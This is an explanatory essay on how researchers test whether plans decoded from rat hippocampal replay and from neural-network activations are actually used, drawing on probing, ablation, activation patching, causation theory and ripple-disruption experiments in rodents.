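# Testing whether decoded plans are used, in rodent brains and in neural networks

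## What is a decoded plan, and why is decoding one not enough?

A decoded plan is a set of future actions, places or words that researchers read out of the activity of a brain or an artificial neural network before any of them has occurred. In rats, this activity comes mostly from the hippocampus, which mammals need for remembering places and events. Recordings there can show a route across a room, compressed into about a tenth of a second, shortly before the rat walks it. In artificial networks, the activity consists of numbers, from which researchers can read out where a game-playing program will push a box many moves later, or a word that a language model has yet to write. These results suggest that the animal or network has made a plan and is about to follow it, but they cannot establish this, because decoding shows only that the information is present.

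### Place cells, ripples and replay

Many neurons in the rodent hippocampus are place cells. Each fires when the animal is in a particular place (the cell's place field) and stays mostly silent elsewhere. The fields are rearranged in a different enclosure, so two cells with neighbouring fields in one room may have distant fields in the next. While the animal moves, the joint activity of many place cells gives an accurate estimate of where it is (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*).

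When a rat stops to eat, groom or rest, or falls asleep, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, or ripples for short. These are bursts of fast oscillation, at roughly 140 to 250 cycles a second, that last from a few tens of milliseconds to a little over 100. Place cells fire in rapid succession during these bursts, and the order of firing often traces a path that the animal is not walking at that moment. This is called replay, and most but not all of it coincides with ripples.

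Researchers first found replay in sleeping rats. It ran through the routes of the preceding session about twenty times faster than the rats had run them, and researchers thought it was a way of consolidating memories. Later they found it in waking rats too. Pfeiffer (2018), *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, reviews cases of replay that runs backwards, replay of a different room from the one the animal is in, and replay of a shortcut the rats had never taken between two arms of a maze. A recording of the past could not contain that shortcut, and findings like this are one reason many researchers came to suspect that replay also serves planning.

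### From spikes to a path

To decode a path, researchers first measure each cell's average firing rate at every position while the rat is running. Call this f_i(x) for cell i at position x. They then take a short window of activity during a pause, count the spikes n_i that each cell fired in it, and calculate which position would best explain those counts. If the cells fire independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution and all positions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

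P(x | spikes) ∝ [∏ f_i(x)^n_i] × exp(−τ ∑ f_i(x)),

where τ is the length of the window and both the product and the sum run over all the cells.

To see how decoding works with two cells, suppose cell A fires at 20 spikes a second at the left end of a track and 1 at the right end, and cell B does the reverse. If A fires once in a 20-millisecond window and B stays silent, the left end is twenty times as probable as the right. If only B fires in the next window, the odds reverse. With a hundred or more cells and windows that advance by 5 milliseconds, the estimate moves along the track in small steps, and that sequence of estimates is the decoded path.

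Random spikes sometimes produce a path too, so researchers compare the real data with shuffled data. They reassign spikes among the cells or shift the place fields, decode again, and count how often the shuffled data yield a path as good as the real one. But Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that giving one cell's spikes to several others assumes more independence than real neurons have, which probably leads researchers to count too many events as replay.

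Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used this method to decode where rats were about to go. They recorded up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once in each of four rats, in an arena two metres square with 36 identical wells. One well, called Home, held chocolate milk. After drinking there, the rat had to find a second, randomly chosen well before Home was refilled. Home moved every day, and the random well never repeated during the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips back to Home joined a new starting point to a newly learned goal. The rats remembered Home, reaching it faster and by shorter routes than the random wells.

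During the pauses, Pfeiffer and Foster decoded 2,028 paths, which were 40 centimetres to 2 metres long and lasted about 100 milliseconds on average. When the rat was away from Home, these paths ended at Home more often than in any other part of the arena. They also matched the rat's next movements. The experimenters drew rings of increasing radius around the rat and measured, at each ring, the angle between the decoded path and the path the rat walked. The angles clustered around zero for the walk the rat was about to take, and spread much more widely for the walk it had just finished. The same held in the first 19 trials, when the routes were new, and when the rat went somewhere other than Home. The decoded paths agreed better with the rat's future route than with its current heading, so they did not simply represent whatever lay in front of it.

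The method is still in use. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* applies the same kind of decoder to neural activity in the three seconds before an animal sets off, and reports firing sequences that differ depending on where the animal is about to go.

The match between replay and behaviour is nonetheless loose. Pfeiffer calls it "far from deterministic". Some rats took another route to the same endpoint, some followed the decoded path for a while and then left it, and a few never touched it. He also describes rats that had received mild shocks at one end of a track. Just before they turned back from that end, their replay extended into the shock zone. If replay guided those rats, it helped them avoid the path it represented. Agreement between path and behaviour is therefore a poor test of use, because a rat might draw on a decoded path and reject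 it, or walk the decoded route without having drawn on it.

### Probes in artificial networks

In an artificial network the counterpart of spikes is activations, the numbers that its units compute on the way from input to output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations while they leave the network itself alone. If g is the list of activations, the probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer and scores that answer as

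logit = w·g,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest logit is the probe's prediction.

The place-cell decoder has almost the same form. The logarithm of the formula above is a weighted sum of spike counts, with log f_i(x) as the weights, minus a term that depends only on position. Pfeiffer and Foster took the weights from the rat's position while it ran, and found only afterwards that the decoded paths matched its future path. Researchers who look for a plan in a network, by contrast, usually fit the weights directly to future behaviour, so the probe will pick up anything in the activations that happens to correlate with that behaviour.

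In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is "model-free": its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. Bush and colleagues let it play 3,000 episodes and then labelled every square, at every step, with what happened there later. One label recorded the direction from which the agent next stepped onto the square, and the other recorded the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off the square. Either label could be "never". The probe for a square received only the 32 activations at the matching location in one layer of the network, and had 160 weights.

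On levels held back from training, these probes did far better than probes given the raw board. The comparison is needed because a powerful enough probe might solve the puzzle by itself, and then its success would not be evidence about the agent. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, so an observer can see how the agent will probably solve the level.

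### Present but unused

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simple example of how a decoded plan can mislead. If a language model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future numbers from its activations. But the model only needs to add two to the last number, so it can produce 8 without using any representation of 12. The probe succeeds because the current number determines the later ones. Any regular behaviour carries this risk, including that of a rat that runs the same track end to end all day. The moving goal and changing starting points in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment remove much of this risk, as do the varied levels of Sokoban.

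A second problem is that networks encode information they have no use for, and varying the tasks does not solve this problem. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. In one design, a probe for tense was then right 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. With random starting representations, accuracy fell to a little over 60%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense was informative in the training data.

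A second experiment used artificial strings instead of natural language. The networks had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information and did the task about as well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

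The hippocampus may also carry unused information. Pfeiffer lists, as one possible account of replay, that it is "an incidental reflection of pre‐existing network assemblies", which are groups of neurons that tend to fire in a set order because of how they are connected. Some experiments found that firing sequences recorded before a rat had ever seen a track matched the order in which the same cells later fired on it. Other researchers looked for this "preplay" and found none, possibly because they used different statistical methods. Even replay that runs to a goal need not involve a search for a route. Pfeiffer sketches a mechanism in which reward strengthens the connections among cells whose fields lie near the goal, so that activity starting at the rat's position tends to drift toward the goal. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* models all replay as reflecting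 learned associations between items and their contexts, whereas other researchers have assigned forward replay to a separate process that supports planning.

The origin of replay does not determine whether the brain uses it, because downstream neurons could act on a sequence even if it arose as a by-product. Whether replay is used depends on what those neurons do with it. In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) make the related point that experimenters naturally plot neural activity along familiar axes such as space and time, but the measures that matter in the brain are those that downstream neurons can use.

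A common cause is the hardest possibility to rule out by recording alone. A rat's memory of the Home well might guide its walking through one set of connections and bias its replay through another. The decoded path would then predict the walk very well, but deleting the replay would not change the walk.

### Interfering with the plan

Experimenters have to interfere with the network or brain to tell these cases apart. Ablation removes a feature or component from a network's computation, for example by setting it to zero. The closest counterpart in animals is closed-loop disruption, in which equipment detects a brain event, such as a ripple, as it starts and immediately stimulates or silences neurons to cut it short.

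Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a network with the state from another run. For example, an experimenter can copy the state from a puzzle in which a box should go left into a run on a puzzle in which it should go right. This method has no close counterpart in animals, because experimenters cannot copy the activity of a whole population of neurons from one trial into another.

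Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to push it towards particular content. Animal experiments offer weaker control, because they make some replays more likely without dictating a path. Pfeiffer cites work in which input from outside the hippocampus biased what it replayed, and in which stimulating its dopamine inputs made cells more likely to reactivate in patterns from a recently explored environment.

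Bush and colleagues start by probing for a plan and, in the last of three steps, intervene on the plan they decoded. Hanna and Ameisen also require more than observational evidence before they call something planning. In a rat, the same test would be to remove the decoded path, or make it lead to a different well, and see whether the animal still goes where it would have gone otherwise.

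## What would show that a decoded plan is used?

Experiments that remove a decoded plan and experiments that replace it with another can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether the plan is used. Some results can also seem to prove use when they don't, so it helps to decide before running the experiments what each possible result would mean.

### Five tests

Evidence that a rat or a network uses a decoded plan can come from five tests, in roughly rising order of strength:

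1. Decodability: a decoder or probe predicts the act from activity that precedes it.
2. Removal: behaviour suffers when the experimenter takes the plan away. If it does, the plan is necessary for the behaviour.
3. Specific removal: taking away one plan impairs the acts that match it and spares the rest.
4. Insertion: putting in a different plan produces the act that matches the new plan.
5. Readout: the experimenter finds the later cells, layers or components that take the plan as input, and blocking them cancels the plan's effect.

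*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Information is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new data of the same kind as the probe's training data. A probe for the position of a target object could pass this test by always reporting the position of a red mug, if the mug was the only target during training. Information is strongly decodable if the same probe still gives the right answer, without retraining, when researchers alter the inputs. Even strongly decodable information may be an unused leftover from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out.

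In amnesic probing, a type of removal test, researchers erase from a language model the information that a probe found there, and then measure the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the finding that how well a probe reads a piece of information need not correlate with how much that information matters to the task. But removal can also disrupt behaviour for reasons unrelated to the plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts a zebra finch's song, although the birds recover from permanent damage to the same area.

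Specific removal and insertion both test for a content-specific effect, meaning that changing what the plan represents changes behaviour to match. Sensory neuroscience has good examples, and *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) reviews several of them. Neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain fire most for motion in one preferred direction, and stimulating them biases the monkey's report of motion towards that direction. Activating the part of the cortex that responds to sweetness made mice react as if to something sweet, even while they were tasting salt. With plans, the experimenter also has to say in advance which act would count as a match. For example, some rats turned back just after replaying a path into a zone where they had received shocks. If those rats used the replay, inserting a path into the zone should make them turn back.

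The readout test is demanding because one event can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, deleting a plan might change activity in later cells, and silencing those cells might impair the choice, while deleting the plan leaves the choice intact. The experimenter therefore has to insert a plan while blocking the cells suspected of reading it out, to see whether the plan still affects behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen ran a related check when they boosted planning features in a language model while holding its other features fixed.

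### Four choosers

Four hypothetical choosers, A, B, C and D, could be rats at a fork in a maze or small neural networks. On each trial, the reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each chooser picks the correct side 90% of the time. Before each choice, an experimenter decodes a plan that always points to the rewarded side, so it matches the choice on 90% of trials. The four choosers work differently, but an experimenter who only records from them cannot tell them apart.

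| Chooser | Relation to the plan | Correct after ablation | Follows an inserted opposite plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the plan | 50% | 90% |
| B | Carries the plan as a by-product | 90% | 10% |
| C | Reads the plan, but has a backup | 85% | 90% |
| D | Needs the activity, ignores its content | 50% | 10% |

A follows its plan except for a slip on one trial in ten. Without a plan it has to guess, and with an opposite plan it usually goes to the wrong side. B finds the reward using other information, perhaps smell, which also produces the plan. Removing or replacing the plan doesn't affect B's choice, so B goes to the side of an inserted opposite plan only when it slips. C follows its plan when there is one and otherwise uses a second method, which is right 85% of the time. D also learns the correct side from another source, but it can act on this only when the plan activity is present,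 perhaps because the activity keeps it alert. An opposite plan does this just as well, so D still chooses correctly.

An experimenter who relied on ablation alone would correctly conclude that A uses the plan and B does not, but would wrongly conclude that D uses it and C does not. As D and C show, necessity is neither sufficient nor required for use. Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. The plan activity is causally relevant in both A and D, but its role includes supplying the chooser with a direction only in A.

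C's small loss is also easy to miss. An experimenter needs nearly 700 trials with ablation and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting A's fall to 50% takes fewer than 20 of each. With a hundred trials per condition, an experimenter would usually mistake C for B.

Removing specific plans may not separate A from D. If the experimenter deletes only leftward plans, both fail on left trials and do well on right trials. D fails on left trials because it then has no plan activity. The test works better if each pause contains several bursts of activity, some tracing the route to the reward and others tracing different paths. Deleting the bursts that trace the rewarded route would then make A fail, while deleting the same number of other bursts would not. Either deletion would impair D about equally.

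Real animals may also mix strategies. A rat that behaved like A on half its trials and like B on the other half would be right on 70% of trials after ablation and follow an inserted opposite plan on 50%. A rat whose plan weakly influenced its choice on every trial could produce the same averages.

Insertion also has a weakness, because the inserted activity may be stronger than anything that occurs naturally, or different in kind. A chooser like B might not use its ordinary plan but still be affected by an artificial one. Panzeri and colleagues warn that experimenters can overestimate the importance of patterns that drive behaviour well but rarely occur naturally. They propose weighting the results by how often each pattern normally occurs.

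All four choosers pass the decodability test, but a representation can matter even when a probe decodes it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activations that corresponded to objects could flip the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. An intervention is therefore worth running even when a probe does poorly. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. The final layer carried the count much as B carries its plan.

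### Causes with a backup

Chooser C raises a problem that philosophers of causation have discussed for decades. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard case of causation without such dependence. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees her pull the trigger and so does not fire. If she had not fired, he would have, and the dictator would still have died. The death therefore does not depend on her action, although she plainly caused it. Philosophers call this preemption.

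Lewis concluded that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so he defined a cause as something connected to its effect by a chain of dependences. The bullet in flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet because by then the second assassin has refrained from shooting. An experimenter could use the same timing with C by letting the plan form, waiting until the backup has stopped, and then silencing the cells that received the plan. If the backup cannot restart in time, C has to guess.

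Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a different remedy, which is easier to carry out in a network. His example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. Write ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for the two hits, and BS for the bottle shattering, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

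SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH.

In the actual case, both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we remove Suzy's throw, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still breaks. Halpern's rule lets us freeze other variables at their actual values. With BH frozen at 0, the bottle doesn't break when we remove Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits without it, and the rule doesn't let us set SH to 0 when its actual value was 1. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the same example and reaches the same conclusion about both throws.

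Under this rule, the experimenter tests C by keeping the backup idle, as it is on ordinary trials, and then ablating the plan. Accuracy should fall from 90% to 50%. But in B, the route that finds the reward is active on ordinary trials, so freezing it in that state leaves accuracy at 90%. Silencing a second brain area along with the first is a rougher version of this test in animals. Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that exposed a backup by silencing a motor-planning area in one hemisphere and then in both.

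Redundancy can also hide a cause without preemption. If two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each is enough to break it, so removing either changes nothing. Mueller shows how this could happen in a network, where two units might each drive a third almost to its maximum, so that losing one makes little difference. He advises researchers to inject activity as well as ablate it, and to count a component as a cause if ablating it harms the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. C's plan barely meets the first condition, because ablating it lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, but it clearly meets the second.

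### Definitions of use

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give a definition that combines decodability with insertion. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and call it causally represented if it meets two conditions. The first is prediction:

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average, for k > t.

Here z_t is the network's internal state at the present step t, s_k is a situation the agent might be in at a later step k, and a_k is the action it would take there. The model m is a simple probe, such as a logistic regression. For example, given z_t and a square the player may reach ten moves from now, m should predict which way the player will move from that square.

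The second condition is causality. The relation must still hold after researchers change z_t. If they edit the internal state so that m predicts "right" instead of "left", the agent must go right.

A and C meet both conditions, while B and D meet only the first. The definition does not require necessity, so it correctly includes C. It also does not require anyone to find the part of the system that reads the plan, so an edit could pass even if it affected the choice by a path that the ordinary plan never takes. The second condition is a matter of degree. In the Sokoban agent, even the most effective probe changed behaviour as intended only part of the time.

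Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish plans from search, which they define as generating several candidate plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. A network could therefore use a plan it produced without comparing alternatives. Some definitions of planning in language models, such as the one in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), require a planned word to influence the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reserves "causally active planning sites" for places that activation patching has confirmed, and calls what probes find "planning-compatible representations".

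Neuroscientists studying perception arrived at similar requirements. Panzeri and colleagues propose reserving the term "neural code" for features of neural activity that carry information about a stimulus and that the animal also uses to choose. A feature can be related to both stimulus and choice and still fail this standard. Suppose that two neurons both fire earlier after a green light than after a blue one, so the sum of their firing times distinguishes the colours. A downstream circuit that has no signal of when the light came on cannot use that sum and can only compare the two firing times. If the animal's choice depends on which neuron fired first, a decoder can read both the colour and the upcoming choice from the pair, but the animal uses none of the colour information to choose.

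To detect such cases, Panzeri and colleagues count the trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly, then compare this count with the number expected if the two were unrelated. If the decoder and the animal are each right on 80% of trials, both would be right on 64% if they were unrelated and on 80% if they were perfectly linked. A more recent toolbox, *MINT*, calculates the overlap from the joint probabilities of stimuli, neural activity and choices. For a plan, the decoded variable is the future act, so this approach needs an independent standard for what the plan should contain, such as the location of the Home well in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena.

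A strong overlap is still a correlation, because the recorded neurons may only receive a copy of the information while other neurons drive the choice. If an experimenter sets the recorded neurons' activity directly, it no longer depends on the input they share with those other neurons, so any remaining relation to the choice must come from the recorded neurons themselves. Experimenters also need recordings of natural activity, since an animal can learn to report an artificial pattern that plays no part in its ordinary perception.

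One study that Panzeri and colleagues review used both methods. Mice located a pole with their whiskers, and both the number and the timing of spikes in their touch cortex carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's response. When the experimenters used light to evoke extra spikes, the mice reported a pole that was not there, but adding information through the timing of those spikes had no further effect. The mice apparently gained nothing from spike timing beyond what they already got from the number of spikes.

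Panzeri and colleagues also distinguish instructive populations of neurons, which supply the information behind a choice, from permissive ones, which affect performance without supplying that information. A's plan is instructive and D's is permissive. B's plan belongs to a third group, populations that carry information about the task but have no causal role in it.

C is a harder case for the account in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021), which sets four criteria for a neural representation: it corresponds to something, it influences behaviour, it does so exclusively, and it serves a purpose. Exclusivity means that the behaviour should fail when the representation is absent. Baker and colleagues argue that if two parallel populations can each drive the behaviour, neither has a good claim to be *the* representation. On a strict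 reading, C's plan would not qualify. But C follows that plan on ordinary trials, so exclusivity is too strict a test of use, even if it is a good test of representation. The later version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022), names correlation, causal role and purpose, and does not list exclusivity as a separate aspect.

The purpose criterion allows for mistakes. A plan can be wrong only if it is supposed to achieve something, just as a map can be wrong because it is supposed to correspond to a particular place. When a rat's replay leads somewhere the rat does not go, whether the replay was a faulty plan or a useful warning depends on its purpose, which decoding cannot determine.

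*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses another proposal, Harding's "use criterion", which requires that a system use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. For decoded plans this loss of generality seems acceptable, since a rat might rely on its plan along a new route and ignore it along a familiar one.

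### Matching manipulations

Most of these manipulations have some counterpart on each side, though often a loose one.

| Aim | In animals | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | Decoder applied to the spikes of many place cells | Probe applied to activations |
| Remove the activity | Closed-loop disruption of ripples | Ablation of a component |
| Remove one content | Closed-loop disruption only when the decoded path leads to a chosen place | Ablation of a single feature or probe direction |
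| Check for side effects | Delayed-stimulation control | Ablation of randomly chosen active features |
| Bias the content | Outside input or stimulation that makes some replays more likely | Steering |
| Replace the content | No close counterpart | Activation patching |
| Block the reader | Silencing a target area or the connections to it | Freezing or patching later components |
| Keep a backup idle | Silencing a second area as well | Fixing other components at their normal values |

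In the delayed-stimulation control, the experimenter gives the same stimulation shortly after each ripple, which leaves the ripple intact. If stimulation during ripples impairs the rat and delayed stimulation does not, the electrical pulse alone cannot explain the impairment. But the control does not separate A from D, because it preserves the ripple's content and all its other properties.

Most interventions in animals are blunt in this way. Baker and colleagues note that perturbations of the brain generally vary along only a few dimensions, which makes it hard to test one part of a representation separately from the whole. Researchers can be far more selective in a network, but they still have to decide what counts as turning a unit off. Mueller considers setting a unit to zero unprincipled unless zero is its normal resting value, and many researchers use the unit's average activation instead.

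### Learning animals and frozen networks

A rat keeps learning throughout an experiment, so a ripple during a pause might help it choose the next turn or store the outcome of the last one. Disrupting the ripple could therefore impair the current choice or the memory that later choices depend on, and either would lead to more errors.

The timing of the errors can help show whether disrupting ripples impairs learning or choice. Suppose an experimenter disrupts ripples on every trial while rats learn a maze. After five days the rats are right 60% of the time, compared with 90% for control rats. On the sixth day the experimenter leaves the ripples alone. If accuracy jumps to 90% at once, the rats had learned the maze and lacked only what ripples contribute at the moment of choice. If accuracy starts near 60% and climbs slowly, the disruption had impaired learning.

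Experimenters can also mix disrupted and undisrupted trials at random. Harm to the present choice should then affect only the disrupted trials, while harm to learning should carry over to later ones. This test works less well when the correct choice depends on the previous trial, because the same ripple may then come just after an event the rat must remember and just before the choice that depends on it. Over many sessions, a rat might also learn to manage without its ripples, so a chooser that began like A would end up like C.

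Researchers usually study a network after training, when its weights are frozen. Ablation then cannot impair learning, so any effect must come from the computation under way. Researchers can also run the same input twice from the same starting state, once with the ablation and once without, which is impossible with a rat. An edit can still have lasting effects within an episode, because a Sokoban agent carries its internal state from step to step and a language model takes its own earlier words as input. Those effects end when the researchers reset the network. To find out whether plan-like activity helps a network learn, they would have to intervene during training.

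## Does suppressing ripples after learning weaken memory?

Disrupting a ripple can impair either learning or choice, so some experimenters disrupt ripples only when the animal has no choice to make. After a session on a maze, a rat sleeps or rests for an hour or more, and its hippocampus keeps producing ripples. According to a long-standing hypothesis, these ripples consolidate memories, turning new, fragile ones into lasting ones. If so, disrupting them after training should make the rat remember less the next day.

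Recordings had already linked ripples in sleep to learning. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, trained rats to find food in three fixed places and recorded from the hippocampus for two hours after each session. Ripples became more frequent in deep sleep after the early sessions, but this also happened in rats that received rewards at random while they explored. In the rats learning where the food was, the rate then rose further, and this rise correlated with later improvement on the maze. These findings were only correlations, so testing whether memory depends on ripples required suppressing them.

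### How closed-loop disruption works

In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) suppressed ripples with a method that has since become common. They lowered electrodes into CA1, a region of the hippocampus where ripples are easy to record, and filtered the signal to keep only ripple frequencies. Whenever the filtered signal crossed a threshold, the equipment sent a single half-millisecond electrical pulse to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres that links the left and right hippocampus.

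The pulse silences the hippocampus by first exciting it. Neurons on both sides, including interneurons, which inhibit other cells, fire at once. This inhibition, a flow of potassium out of the neurons, and the loss of excitation from cells that have gone quiet then keep the network silent for up to about 100 milliseconds, which is long enough to cut off most ripples.

Girardeau and colleagues used the lowest voltage that interrupted the ripples in each rat, between 5 and 30 volts, and allowed at most five pulses a second. The low voltage matters because the hippocampus connects to much of the brain. In preliminary recordings, strong pulses reduced firing in the prefrontal and cingulate cortex shortly afterwards, while pulses of the strength used in the experiment left the overall firing rate there unchanged.

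The equipment can only react once a ripple has started, so it shortens ripples instead of preventing them. *Disrupting ripples* (Aleman-Zapata, van der Meij and Genzel, 2022), a review of these experiments, notes that in one of them the pulse arrived about a third of the way into the ripple. In tests of another detection system, between 20% and 50% of the ripple had passed before detection, depending on the threshold. Some replay may therefore happen before each pulse, which makes a finding of no effect harder to interpret than a finding of impairment.

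### Slower learning on mazes

Girardeau and colleagues compared three groups of rats. Seven test rats received the pulse as soon as the equipment detected a ripple. Seven delayed-stimulation controls received it 80 to 120 milliseconds later. Twelve more rats had no implants.

All the rats learned a maze with eight arms radiating from a centre. The same three arms held chocolate cereal every day for 15 days, and the rats could orient themselves by objects on the walls of the room. Each rat had three trials a day, and a trial ended when it had found all three rewards or after three minutes. It then spent an hour resting or sleeping in a flowerpot in the middle of the maze. The experimenters delivered stimulation only during that hour. The equipment detected 86% of the ripples.

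They scored each rat's performance as

p = (2/π) × arcsin √(n/N),

where n is the number of baited arms the rat visited and N is its total number of visits. A rat that goes straight to the three baited arms scores 1, and one that needs six visits scores 0.5. (The arcsine makes proportions better suited to standard statistical tests.) Chance is less straightforward, because it depends on how well the rat remembers where it has already been on that trial. A rat that guesses but never enters the same arm twice needs 6.75 visits on average to find all the food, and a rat that guesses with no such memory needs almost 15. Girardeau and colleagues used the first, stricter standard.

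By that standard, both control groups performed above chance after five days, while the test rats stayed at chance until day eight. The test rats eventually learned, so the disruption slowed learning but did not prevent it.

The delayed-stimulation control rules out the surgery and the pulse itself as explanations for the difference. Poor sleep is also an unlikely explanation, since the pulses did not change the overall pattern of sleep. Rats in all groups seldom went back to an arm they had already visited on the same trial, so the test rats seem to have had trouble remembering from one day to the next which arms held food.

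A pulse during a ripple removes many more spikes than one delivered a tenth of a second later, because hippocampal neurons fire several times faster during ripples than at other times. The experiment shows that something about the activity in ripples matters for memory, but it could be the amount of firing, the order in which the cells fire, or the places they represent. To separate these possibilities, some later experiments cut short only the replay of one chosen maze.

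Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2009), in *Disruption of Ripple-Associated Hippocampal Activity During Rest Impairs Spatial Learning*, compared each rat with itself. Every day, their rats learned two identical four-armed mazes and rested for an hour after each. The experimenters disrupted ripples during the rest after only one of the mazes, and the rats learned the other maze, which was followed by undisturbed rest, significantly faster. This design controls for differences between animals and for any lasting harm from the stimulation, which should have slowed learning on both mazes.

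The experiment has two weaknesses. Only five rats contributed results, and one of those stopped after three days. The control hour involved no stimulation, so the experiment alone cannot rule out the possibility that electrical pulses weaken a fresh memory regardless of their timing. The delayed pulses in Girardeau and colleagues' experiment make that unlikely, and the two studies are more convincing together.

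In Ego-Stengel and Wilson's experiment too, the rats caught up on the disrupted maze after little more than a week, possibly because an hour of disruption left the rest of the day for consolidation. Aleman-Zapata and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that supports this explanation. Rats had a single training session on a plus-shaped maze, followed by four hours of disruption. When tested a day later, they showed no sign of having learned, much like rats that had been kept awake after training. Rats performed above chance after delayed pulses or no pulses.

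The hippocampus may also compensate during the disruption itself. The same review describes a 2014 experiment by Girardeau's group in which ripples became more frequent when the experimenters disrupted them during sleep after spatial learning. The increase did not appear with delayed pulses, or when the rats had only foraged at random in a familiar arena. It apparently depends on the rats having learned something, since moving through a space was not enough to produce it.

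### What happens to the firing patterns

These maze experiments measured behaviour, so they didn't show what the lost ripples would have done to the neurons. Van de Ven, Trouche and colleagues (2016) examined the neurons directly, in mice, in *Hippocampal Offline Reactivation Consolidates Recently Formed Cell Assembly Patterns during Sharp Wave-Ripples*. They disrupted ripples with light instead of the electrical pulse. They used a virus to give the main excitatory neurons of CA1 a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash silenced them within about three milliseconds without exciting them first. The equipment detected about 80% of ripples, on average just before their peak.

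A mouse explored an enclosure for about 25 minutes, rested in its sleep box for an hour and then explored the same enclosure again. The experimenters divided the first visit into windows of 25 milliseconds and searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly fired together. Each group, or assembly pattern, has a weight w_i for every neuron i, showing how much that neuron contributes. The strength of the pattern at time t is then

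R(t) = ∑ w_i w_j z_i(t) z_j(t), summed over all i ≠ j,

where z_i(t) is the neuron's firing rate relative to its own average. Because the sum leaves out the terms in which i = j, one very active cell cannot produce a high score, and at least two have to fire together. Most patterns were active in particular parts of the enclosure, although the search had used no information about where the mouse was.

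After seven mice explored a new enclosure, using light to silence their neurons during ripples weakened the return of the enclosure's activity patterns on the second visit. The patterns were stronger when the light was flashed at random times instead. Silencing neurons during ripples made no difference when the mice already knew the enclosure well, so the light did not simply damage whatever patterns were present. The effect was limited to recent experience, as one would expect if ripples consolidate memories.

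The impairment was also limited to the new patterns that had grown steadily stronger throughout the first visit to a new enclosure, which were about 40% of the total. Most of the others had strengthened for only a few minutes and then levelled off. With ripples silenced, the steadily growing patterns were no stronger on the second visit than they would have been in a different enclosure. The patterns that had levelled off early represented places just as precisely, and they came back as usual. A mouse without its ripples would therefore still have had a partial map of the new enclosure.

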